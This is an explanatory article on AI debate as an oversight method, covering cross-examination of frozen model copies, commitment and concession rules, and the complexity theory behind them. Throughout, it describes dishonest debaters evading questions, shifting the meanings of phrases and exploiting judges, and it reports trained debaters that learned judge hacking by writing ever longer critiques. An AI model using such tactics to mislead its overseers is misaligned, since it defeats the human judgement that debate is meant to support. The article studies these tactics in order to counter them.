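# Cross-examination, binding commitments and concession rules in AI debate

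## How a debate is judged and how dishonest debaters win

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer or check on their own. Two debaters, usually copies of one AI model, argue about a question, and a judge decides which is right. The judge, a person or a weaker model, knows less about the question than the debaters do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

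Debate was intended mainly as a way to train models. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to earn higher ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The ratings stop being useful once raters cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one. In debate, a model is rewarded when the judge rules in its favor over an opponent that looks for its mistakes. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

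A dishonest debater, meaning one that defends a wrong answer, can win, often by exploiting how few rules ordinary argument has. Cross-examination, binding commitments, penalties for contradiction and rules on conceding are meant to prevent this.

### The basic game

Both debaters see the question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner by a given criterion, such as who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering up the other's mistakes.

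Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge should not end it just because they feel certain, since they may have felt certain of Bali before hearing about the passport.

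The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply, so most of the relevant considerations, such as the beaches or the February weather, never come up. A debater who abandons that line for a new one, as Alice would by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. Showing a flaw in one of the opponent's points is enough to win, however many others the opponent has made.

The same narrowing can settle questions too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

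Irving and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove a general result about debates in which the human judge is replaced by a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the question. If the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, debates before such a judge can settle every question in the class PSPACE, roughly those that a computer can answer with a manageable amount of memory and no time limit. A judge that checks one answer with no opponent can settle only questions in NP, a class within PSPACE where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check.

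For real debates, the paper relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." It treats this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. The claim holds in the prime-number debate because Alice's figures are exact, she cannot refuse to split a range, Bob can tell which half is wrong, and the judge can check the last step. Arguments in ordinary language are not guaranteed to have any of these features.

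### OpenAI's experiments with human debaters

A team at OpenAI tested debate with people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work as a search for rules that give experts an incentive to help someone who cannot check what they say. A physicist paid according to how good their answers looked to a layperson would have reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. The team expected the same of a model trained on lay ratings, so they used human experts to stand in for future AI systems. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer.

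The team settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a grasp of concepts and little calculation. A good question was one that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument for the answer. Suitable questions were hard to find. For a puzzle about slinkies, videos clearly showed what happens, but the debaters and experimenters could not easily find a compelling explanation of why. While building the dishonest case for other puzzles, the team found that the question was underspecified and a different answer was reasonable. Such questions are no use for testing debate, because a judge who picks the supposedly wrong answer may not be mistaken.

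In the earliest plan, debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk read the transcripts and gave verdicts. The team meant to compare those verdicts with the workers' guesses before reading anything, and with their answers after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush, and the team then brought in better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

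Barnes and colleagues then set a target that judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They preferred this target to a statistical comparison partly because it was quicker to measure. They also wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small improvement over a poor starting point would not show.

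The evidence from this work is informal. Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in 2021 that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for it, and the team's account relies on worked examples rather than a count of wrong verdicts under each format. The work is good evidence that free-text debate can defeat an able and patient judge, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

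Barnes also explained to Filan why a cleverer judge would not solve the problem. A judge who hears two physicists each allege a flaw in the other's argument cannot tell which allegation to pursue. The debaters do know, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

### Evasion, framing and shifting meanings

One of the team's puzzles is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. According to neorich, a poster on Physics Forums, the book's answer is that it stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did. The book also includes an iceberg with a pocket of unfrozen water inside, where the level again stays the same, and one with a railway spike inside, where it falls.

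In a debate on this subject, the honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant. Barnes and colleagues describe this as pretending to be confused to gain time. Debaters could evade questions like this with little penalty because judges struggled to track which ones had been answered. In many debates, each debater ended up repeating slightly different versions of their most appealing point.

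The dishonest debater also tried to control the framing by asking why the honest debater gave the same answer for two icebergs of different density. To answer, the honest debater has to discuss density, which does differ between the icebergs but does not determine what happens to the water level. In other debates, the dishonest debater broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. A judge who looks for a false statement in such an argument may find none. The team had the impression that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack their opponent's breakdown than when they presented their own.

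The hardest tactic to stop was shifting the meaning of a phrase. A debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the whole object, including the air. If that object's displacement increased, the water would spill, but it doesn't increase. "The iceberg" could also mean only the ice left after the air escapes. The ice does displace more than before, but it may only be filling room that the air used to take up, so the water need not spill. The debater says the phrase meant the whole object if the opponent disputes the spill, and the ice if the opponent disputes the increase in displacement.

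In general, the dishonest debater claims that X is true and that X implies Y. Each claim is true under a different meaning of X, but neither meaning makes both true. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The judge cannot rule against whoever is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to a few hundred characters will be ambiguous too. Explaining the switch in meaning uses up that space, and the judge already finds displacement confusing.

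The team first used recursion to deal with evasion. The debaters chose one disputed claim, the next round covered only that claim, and whoever won the final round won the debate. This made it harder to change the subject, but it made shifting meanings a more prominent problem, because a claim taken out of context can be interpreted in more ways.

Debates can also use four other kinds of rule. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made an earlier statement, with no knowledge of what followed, and show the judge its answers. A commitment rule makes a debater commit to a claim before knowing how the opponent will attack it. A contradiction penalty makes a debater lose the debate, or part of its score, if its statements conflict. A concession rule lets a debater accept an objection or switch to the opponent's answer, and determines how that affects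 the verdict.

### What would show that a rule works

The direct test of a rule is to run the same questions with the same debaters and judges, with and without the rule, and count the wrong verdicts. A wrong verdict is a decision for the wrong answer or against a correct one. Both kinds of error matter, because a rule that only makes judges more suspicious could reduce one and increase the other. The judge's reading time should also stay the same, because otherwise a rule that adds material to the transcript might help only by giving the judge more to read. Human judges remember questions they have already judged, so testing with them requires two similar groups.

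Irving and colleagues ran a small test of this form without language. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six pixels between them to an image classifier, which acted as judge. The honest program won 74.4% of the time when its dishonest opponent could adapt its lie during play, and 88.9% when the opponent had to name a false digit at the start.

A rule that sounds helpful may also have no effect. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the rebuttals from debates between language models about code and logic problems, and the judge's performance did not measurably change.

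The OpenAI team made no such comparison for its own rules, which combined recursion, simultaneous moves, cross-examination and a choice between conceding and challenging each objection. If debates under these rules went better than free-text ones, any of the changes could have been responsible.

Most later studies instead test whether debate does better than consultancy, in which the judge talks with a single adviser who argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. Michael and colleagues assigned the adviser the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, and doubled the adviser's length limit so that each round contained as much argument as a round of debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge cannot check the only expert, who may be arguing for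 a falsehood. Their judges were correct 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. This is evidence that having an opponent helps, but it does not show which of the debate's rules helped, since the debates and consultancies differed in much more than one rule.

Consultancy is also easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win for debate shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Elasky and colleagues use a fairer version called open consultancy, in which the adviser works out an answer and defends it. But if the adviser is usually right, a judge can score well by believing everything it says. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, chose the correct side on a sample of school mathematics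 problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge who trusted it blindly would have been right just as often.

They propose measuring how much a debater gains by telling the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer when the debater argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer when the debater argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A rule that cut p_false to 0.4 would raise the difference to about 0.69. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the measure is equivalent to the judge's accuracy, so counting wrong verdicts is enough.

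A judge's prior beliefs can also distort the count. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer before and after the debate, because a judge who already knew the answer would otherwise make the debate look effective. Researchers, however, have to know the right answer. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes reading comprehension with long texts as a common stand-in for questions beyond human expertise. Only the debaters can read the text.

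### Assigned, mistaken and trained debaters

A rule that stops one kind of dishonest debater may not stop another. In many experiments, researchers assign one debater the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues designed a game in which nobody has to lie, because both debaters may defend the same answer. They still made one player lie in their experiments, and noted that this is especially useful with human debaters, who may be inclined to tell the truth anyway. If the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy for a debater who is free to choose.

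Assigning debaters to wrong answers ensures that those answers get defended, but the people or models defending them may do it badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that on subjective questions, language models were more persuasive when the assigned position matched their stated beliefs. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their benchmark, which assumes that current models can imitate dishonesty reasonably well when instructed to. If a debate rule is tested only against unconvincing dishonest debaters, it may seem more effective than it is.

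Other debaters are wrong but sincere. Elasky and colleagues had one model, the proposer, solve a problem and another, the critic, decide whether to agree, so each argued for its own view. A human example is the forum poster neorich, who accepted the book's answer for the icebergs with water and with a spike, but argued that the water level should fall for the one with an air bubble, because the air's weight helps push the iceberg down until the air escapes. A sincere debater has no reason to dodge questions and may answer all of them consistently. Rules against evasion and contradiction therefore help little, and the judge depends on an opponent who can find the error.

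Debaters trained to win can discover tactics that nobody thought to assign. OpenAI looked for such tactics from people in August 2020, when *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to test its rules adversarially. Training can also help the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a gain of 4 percentage points in correct verdicts after models had practised winning. But a debater may instead learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right, which is called judge hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this in preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. With no limit on length, the critic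 wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers.

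## Cross-examining a frozen copy of a debater

A dishonest debater who shifts the meaning of a phrase has to know where the attack will come before choosing a meaning. Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination so that the question goes to a frozen copy of the debater, restored to the moment of an earlier statement, which lacks that knowledge. Barnes explained to Filan that a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it, before learning what happened next.

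Barnes first wanted debaters to write down every claim they would need, and then argue only by referring to items on that list. This proved unworkable because the debate could go in too many directions, and an opponent could always look for a question that nothing on the list would answer. Barnes took the problem to Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had once done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and suggested putting the question to a copy of the debater without the later knowledge. This copy makes the list unnecessary, because the debater only has to answer the questions that the opponent actually asks.

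### The procedure

Barnes and colleagues built the rule into a format with several rounds. In each round, the debaters simultaneously write arguments of two to four claims each, then object to parts of each other's argument. An argument can have at most 250 characters, including the claim it supports, and a debater's objections can have at most 250 characters in total. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round.

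A debater who wants to cross-examine does so instead of making an argument:

1. The questioner picks something the opponent wrote earlier. It can be a claim, an objection or an answer from a previous cross-examination.
2. The experimenters create a copy of the opponent as it was directly after writing that text.
3. The questioner writes a question of at most 200 characters, and the copy answers in at most 200.
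4. The questioner can ask again a moderate number of times, such as ten. The copies cannot communicate with each other.
5. The questioner chooses which answer to show to the judge.

The chosen question and answer then appear in the transcript, with a note of who answered. The judge does not see the rest of the questioning, so it adds nothing to the judge's reading time. The chosen exchange takes the place of an argument the questioner could have made.

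Exposing an inconsistency would achieve little if the judge treated it as one more point to weigh, so Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. If a judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied, that debater should lose, however good the rest of their case looks. The assumption is false if both debaters are lying, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not change the best strategy, provided that judges who make the assumption prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect training.

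Letting the questioner pick one answer out of ten makes it easier to catch a debater who wavers, but it could also make an honest debater look inconsistent if their answers vary by chance.

### A claim with two readings

The dishonest debater in the earlier example argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. Each reading of X supports only one of these two claims.

| Reading of X | Is X true? | Does X imply Y? |
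|---|---|---|
| X1 | Yes | No |
| X2 | No | Yes |

A frozen copy must choose a reading of X without knowing which step the honest debater will object to. If it says X1, the honest debater objects that X does not imply Y and shows the judge the copy's answer. If it says X2, the honest debater objects that X is false. Either answer is useful because the honest debater can ask before deciding what to object to.

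The copies could also answer at random, but repeating the question makes this a poor strategy. If each copy chooses between the two readings by coin toss, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512. If each copy chooses X1 90% of the time, at least one of the ten will disagree with the others in about 65% of cases. If all ten choose X1, the honest debater can attack that reading.

Barnes and colleagues accept that an ambiguity this simple doesn't require copies, because the honest debater could just ask during the debate which reading was meant. The problem arises when X has too many possible readings for the debaters to settle in the amount of text a judge can read. At least two readings will then remain, and the dishonest debater can switch between them. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask many clarifying questions out of the judge's sight and show the judge only the one that matters.

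Cross-examining a frozen copy is meant to force a debater to construct the whole argument at the start and stick to it. Barnes and colleagues call their general case for this "hand-wavy". A formal version of the rule extends debate to questions beyond PSPACE, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano list cross-examination as their solution to ambiguity. They report that it does not solve the separate problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

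### Counting primes and melting icebergs

A short debate about prime numbers gives a simple example of the procedure. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine. In the next round, about the primes up to 10, the dishonest debater claims five and the honest debater claims four. To reach five, the dishonest debater has to claim three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two "between 5 and 10".

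The second claim depends on whether "between" includes 5. If 5 is included, the two primes are 5 and 7 and the claim is true, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice, so the total of five does not follow. If 5 is excluded, the ranges do not overlap, but the only prime in the second range is 7, so the claim is false.

The honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =, which leave little room for another vague answer. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then objects that this range contains only one prime, which the judge can verify by checking five numbers. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the structure of the argument instead.

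In Irving and colleagues' debate about primes, Alice could not escape because her ranges were exact. Here, one ordinary word gave the dishonest debater a way out until the cross-examination removed it.

The iceberg debate is harder because the concepts are less familiar. The dishonest debater argues that the iceberg sinks lower once its air is gone, and that its greater displacement makes the water spill. The honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or of the ice alone. Barnes and colleagues work through three possible responses.

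If the copies usually say that it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. The water spills only if the total displacement increases, and more ice below the waterline does not show that the total has increased.

If the copies usually say that "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. That definition makes the air part of the iceberg, and the air escapes instead of sinking.

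In both cases the honest debater can quote an answer from at least one copy, and Barnes and colleagues think the attack should reliably win. They are less sure about the third case, in which the copy refuses to answer or says that neither option is right. They hope the honest debater can rephrase the question to address the copy's complaint or, if that fails, quote the responses as evidence that the opponent is being unhelpful and evasive.

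A copy that rejects both options may be answering honestly. Barnes and colleagues point out that the displacement "due to" the iceberg could also mean the displacement caused by the weight of the ice, which is greater than the volume of ice under the water. "Weight" can also mean either mass times gravity or the force the iceberg exerts downwards, and these differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. An honest debater could have any of these meanings in mind and find both options wrong. Rephrasing gives that debater a chance to say so, and a judge would do well to wait for it before treating a refusal as a sign of dishonesty.

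### Evasive answers

Barnes and colleagues see evasion as the main weakness in their own argument. Cross-examination works by making the dishonest debater choose between a flawed position and an inconsistent one, but a debater who never says anything specific avoids both.

They reply that nobody can win a debate this way, because supporting an answer requires specific claims. Suppose the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether claim C is true, and the copy says that C is badly framed and neither true nor false. If the dishonest debater later relies on C, the honest debater can show the judge that answer. A dishonest debater that avoids affirming C therefore has to argue without it.

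In the free-text debates, the judge had to remember which questions were still unanswered. With cross-examination, the honest debater keeps the opponent's evasive answer and presents it when the opponent relies on the claim in question. Using evasive answers this way should do little harm to an honest debater, who may have good reason to reject a question but would not then base an argument on the claim it contained. The questioner may also cross-examine a copy about an earlier cross-examination answer, for example to ask what a vague reply meant.

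The reply works less well when the honest debater cannot tell in advance which claim the opponent will need. It also depends on the judge recognising that a later statement relies on C, which may be difficult if the dishonest debater rewords it. Some questions have no definite answer. One commenter on the writeup gave the example of whether viruses are alive, where the sensible response is to explain what makes the question unclear, but in 200 characters that could look like evasion.

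Barnes and colleagues thought a dishonest strategy that defeats cross-examination might well exist, probably one that mixes some evasion with some inconsistency.

### Why the copy must not know what came later

The frozen copy has the answer it is defending and everything either debater said up to its own statement, and it still argues to win. But as Barnes and Christiano note, it has no information about which branch of the debate the debaters later pursued. It therefore cannot tell which reply would help its side.

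If a debater instead asks the opponent in the open what "the iceberg" means, the opponent can pick whichever reading answers the objection just raised. Either answer would seem clear and cooperative, and the judge could not tell that the opponent would have given the other one if the objection had been different.

The honest debater could openly ask about a phrase before objecting. But that exchange takes up space in the debate, and the honest debater would have to ask about every phrase that might matter later, including those that seem clear at the time. With a frozen copy, the honest debater can wait until a phrase causes trouble and then ask about it as though no time had passed.

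Another commenter on the writeup preferred not to use a copy. A debater who suspected the opponent of exploiting an ambiguity would instead ask them directly what they meant, and switch to the other line of attack if the answer called for it. The commenter thought this would be more secure but take longer. It also needs a rule that stops the opponent from changing the answer after the debater switches.

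Even with a copy, a question can give too much away. "Does the iceberg include the air?" reveals that someone has noticed the ambiguity, but not which step is in dispute. Adding "If the water spills over" to the start reveals the step too. The questioner has to write questions that would make sense under either line of attack.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that many of the people who did well at judging a model's claims had found contradictions by asking it targeted questions. According to the study, this would probably not work on a competently deceptive model, or on one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent. Questioning a frozen copy makes deception harder, because the copy cannot fit its answers to an argument it has not seen. It does not help with consistent mistakes, because every copy would give the same wrong answer and the opponent would still have to find the error.

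### Running the procedure with a language model

A language model's next answer depends on its parameters, which stay fixed during a debate, and on its context, the text available to it when it responds. An experimenter can therefore easily restore the model to an earlier moment by deleting everything in the context after the chosen statement. The experimenter then adds the question and has the model generate an answer. Repeating the question from the same text can produce different answers, because models usually pick their words with some randomness.

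If the model wrote private notes or reasoning before making the statement, the restored context should include them too. Without them, the copy would have to guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the same approach for its formal debates, where debaters question independent copies that cannot communicate. With a language model, the experimenter gets such a copy by removing debate messages from its context. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives the example of Bob questioning a copy of Alice from two moves earlier. It also proposes giving debaters transparency tools, which reveal something of a model's internal workings, so that Bob could inspect the earlier Alice as well as question it.

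Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a more drastic version, in which a debater can at any point erase the opponent's memory of the current debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The debater then uses the answer in the debate. In the vacation example, Alice could ask a copy of Bob with no memory of the debate whether an expedited passport takes more than two weeks. That copy would not know it was supposed to defend Bali, so it would have even less reason to slant its answer than a copy frozen mid-debate.

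However, a copy whose context has been completely erased cannot explain what a debater meant by a statement, because it has never seen the statement. Alice can use such a copy to find out what the model believes about passports, but to find out what Bob meant by "warmer" she needs a frozen copy that still has his statement in its context. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater needs the frozen copy because the dispute is about what a phrase means.

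In more recent theoretical work, independent copies supply chance outcomes that neither debater controls, rather than explanations. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a protocol, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the debaters work through a long computation with random steps. One debater states the probability that the next step comes out as 1. Each debater then asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol combines the two numbers to decide the step. The result is random if at least one number is truly random and neither copy knows the other's number.

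Barnes and colleagues also assume that the two debaters, as copies of one model, know everything the other knows, so the honest debater would know how the dishonest one was going to answer before asking. A commenter on the writeup doubted this, arguing that two copies of the same person, each racing to solve a separate puzzle, would concentrate on their own puzzles and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters should share their activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text, as well as their parameters. In practice this would probably mean consulting one model twice, once for each side. The respondent conceded that the details were uncertain.

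The theoretical argument relies on this shared knowledge. An honest debater with only a few phrases to check can do without this knowledge by asking the copy and reading the answer before objecting. In a long argument with hundreds of phrases, the debater would need some idea of which questions were worth asking.

### Substitutes for human debaters

Barnes and colleagues tested their rules on people, who can't be restored to an earlier state, so they designed two games meant to create the same incentives as cross-examining a frozen copy.

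The first is good-faith backtracking, which lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an opponent's earlier statement return the debate to the round when the opponent made it. The opponent confirms how they will answer, and the debaters replay the debate from there. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater might attack the spill, believing that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, and then hear that it included the air. The debate would go back, the opponent would confirm that meaning, and the honest debater would attack the sinking instead.

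Once a debate runs to the end without anyone going back, both debaters have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use. Barnes and colleagues regard this as equivalent to making the debaters commit to those answers. Reaching that point could take an extremely long time, but debaters who respect the spirit of the rules can finish quickly.

The game depends on good faith. A debater who expects to lose could keep going back so that the debate never ends. The two debaters also have to discuss openly what they mean, so that they don't keep surprising each other with their answers. Barnes and colleagues thought this much cooperation was fair to assume because they only wanted a way for people to act out a procedure they already believed would work for models. But a test that assumes cooperation cannot show what happens when a debater tries to abuse the procedure.

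The second game replaces the copy with a teammate. Debater A has a partner, A\*, and debater B has a partner, B\*. Both partners leave the room while A and B debate. A and B can write as many notes as they like about what they mean. Both debaters can read all the notes, but the judge cannot.

If A suspects that B has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, A can issue a challenge. B\* then reads the debate and the notes only up to the statement in question and answers the same question. A\* reads the whole debate and both answers, without being told who gave which, and guesses which one came from B\*. If the guess is right, A's team wins the debate. An answer that B has bent to fit the current argument should differ from B\*'s in a way that A\* can recognise. If B has been straightforward, the two answers should be much alike, and A\* should do no better than chance.

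Commenters found several problems with this. One is that A\* will be right half the time by guessing blindly, so a team with less than an even chance of convincing the judge should always issue a challenge. For example, a dishonest team might have only a 10% chance of convincing the judge. Issuing a challenge raises its chance of winning to 50% if a wrong guess loses the debate, or to 55% if the debate continues after a wrong guess. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and said that a challenge made without good grounds should have almost no chance of winning.

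A challenge also leaks information, because A\* reads the entire debate while B\* reads only part of it. A dishonest debater who has given two conflicting answers could issue a challenge just to let A\* see the problem and work out which answer the team should now defend. Limiting each debate to one challenge would not help much, because the dishonest team could use it early to keep the honest team from using it.

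B\* might also cheat by predicting how the debate will go after the notes stop and giving the answer that B will later need. A language model could do the same. Truncating its context removes the record of the later debate, but the model may still be able to guess which of its claims an opponent is most likely to attack.

One commenter proposed a simpler game without A\*. A asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, B and B\* both answer it, and A wins outright if they disagree. This removes the blind guess, but A could ask something so obscure that two honest partners might easily answer differently. B and B\* could also agree beforehand to say yes to everything. The commenter replied that A could word the question so that a yes would help A's side. Another suggestion was to reverse the question at random, so that one partner is asked whether the animal is a dog and the other whether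 it is not.

Yes-or-no questions also miss some of the dishonesty that A\* was meant to detect. In a word-guessing game, a player can keep switching to a new word that fits all the clues given so far, and no single yes-or-no answer will reveal the switch. Asking B\* to name the word would reveal it, but somebody then has to decide whether two different answers really conflict, since one might be "dog" and the other "canine".

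Barnes and colleagues had not tried the team game when they described it, and expected that it would need more work.

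## What cross-examination guarantees in theory, and what escapes it

A mathematical model of debate can include an exact frozen copy of a debater, which people can only imitate. Barnes and colleagues used such a model to show that cross-examination raises the power of debate from the complexity class PSPACE to NEXP. The result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters do not, and a dishonest one can exploit that limit.

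### From PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate can only settle questions in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, because the judge can only read a transcript of polynomial length. A computer with room for one transcript could try every possible debate in turn and work out who wins with perfect play, so it could settle any question that debate can.

A question is in NEXP if a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, even if the proof is exponentially long. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger. One example is whether a given set of tiles with coloured edges can cover a square floor, with 2ⁿ tiles along each side, so that all touching edges match. The proof is a plan of the finished floor, which has more than 10⁶⁰ tiles when n = 100.

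A dishonest debater might claim that a plan exists when it does not. If the opponent asks which tile goes in one position and then which goes next to it, the debater can choose a second tile that matches the first. Two frozen copies of the debater cannot do this, because each is asked about only one position. If the copies answer consistently, their answers to all possible questions form one fixed plan, which is too large to write down but must contain a clash. The opponent asks about the two tiles that clash and shows the judge the answers.

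Barnes and colleagues give a similar example with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that changes its memory in small steps. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its state, meaning the full contents of its memory at a given moment, would be longer than the whole debate if written out. The dishonest debater wrongly claims that the machine ends in state C. To support this, the debater describes state A at the start, B halfway through and C at the end.

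If the judge could read full states, the honest debater could find the wrong step by repeated halving, as in the debate about primes. But the dishonest debater gives only short descriptions, and each description fits many states. This does little harm in the first round. In the example, only one halfway state follows from A and only one leads to C, and these two states differ in at least one bit, a single 0 or 1 in memory. The honest debater asks for that bit and attacks whichever half the answer shows to be wrong.

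By the next round, the descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many middle states may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many some reading of the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater cannot find the faulty half with a manageable number of questions.

Copies frozen at the start of the debate solve this, because they do not know which part of the run the debaters later disputed. If the copies favour one answer for every bit, those answers define a state for every step, as though the dishonest debater had committed to a complete run. The honest debater can then reach the wrong step in that run after about n rounds of halving, and the judge needs to see only the few bits involved in that step. If the dishonest debater gives the same bits as the copies, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the dishonest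 debater changes a bit, the honest debater asks several copies for that bit and shows the judge an answer that contradicts the changed one.

### Checking one step of a long computation

No real debater could search 2ⁿ steps for an error when n is large. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a result for debaters who can do only a manageable amount of work. They call their model doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient.

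The debate is about a computation that follows known instructions for T steps, some of which call for a human judgement. Debater A claims that the final answer is yes, and debater B disputes it:

1. A writes out the result of every step.
2. B points to one step that A got wrong and to the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those results and checks the step, asking for a human judgement if the step requires one. A wins if the step is correct.

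If the answer is yes, A can write out the true computation and pass any check. If not, A's version contains a wrong step, which B can find by running the computation once. So the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The table gives the costs up to constant factors. S is the amount of memory the computation uses, l is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgement.

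| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A fixed number |
| Cross-examination, random judgement | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Without cross-examination, the debaters repeatedly halve the computation, and the judge has to read a full memory state each time, or about 20 states for a million steps. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the information needed for one step.

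This protocol barely needs frozen copies, because A cannot change what is already written. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination to include questioning independent copies and letting the judge read selected parts of the transcript, and this proof relies on the selective reading. The protocol also works only when a debater can write out the whole computation, so it does not cover the exponentially long proofs in NEXP.

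A may also have to come up with the solution, for example by drafting a contract and arguing that each clause is sound. People would judge only the disputed step, however long the contract was. During training, the debaters predict human judgements from what they have already learned, so only the judge's questions take up people's time. After training, the debate runs without people, and its users trust A's answer unless B points out a flaw.

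People do not always agree, so a step that needs human judgement may have no single correct result. In the version for random judgement, A states the probability that a person would say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out a study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

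An error of around 1/T in these probabilities is hard to detect in one step, but repeated over T steps it could change the result. The theorem therefore requires that if the probabilities of human answers change by at most δ, the probability of a final yes changes by less than K × δ. K can be as large as T, but the judge saves work only if K² is much smaller than T.

The guarantee is also weaker. An honest A wins at least 3/5 of the time when the claim is correct, and a dishonest A wins at most 2/5 of the time when it is wrong. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap. The proof addresses how the amount of work grows, not how to keep it small in practice. Even with K = 1, its constants require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step.

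The theorem allows for disagreement between people, but not for mistakes that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work if human judgement is wrong on some questions.

### Obfuscated arguments

These protocols require the honest debater to find the wrong step. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find it, even if both know the conclusion is false.

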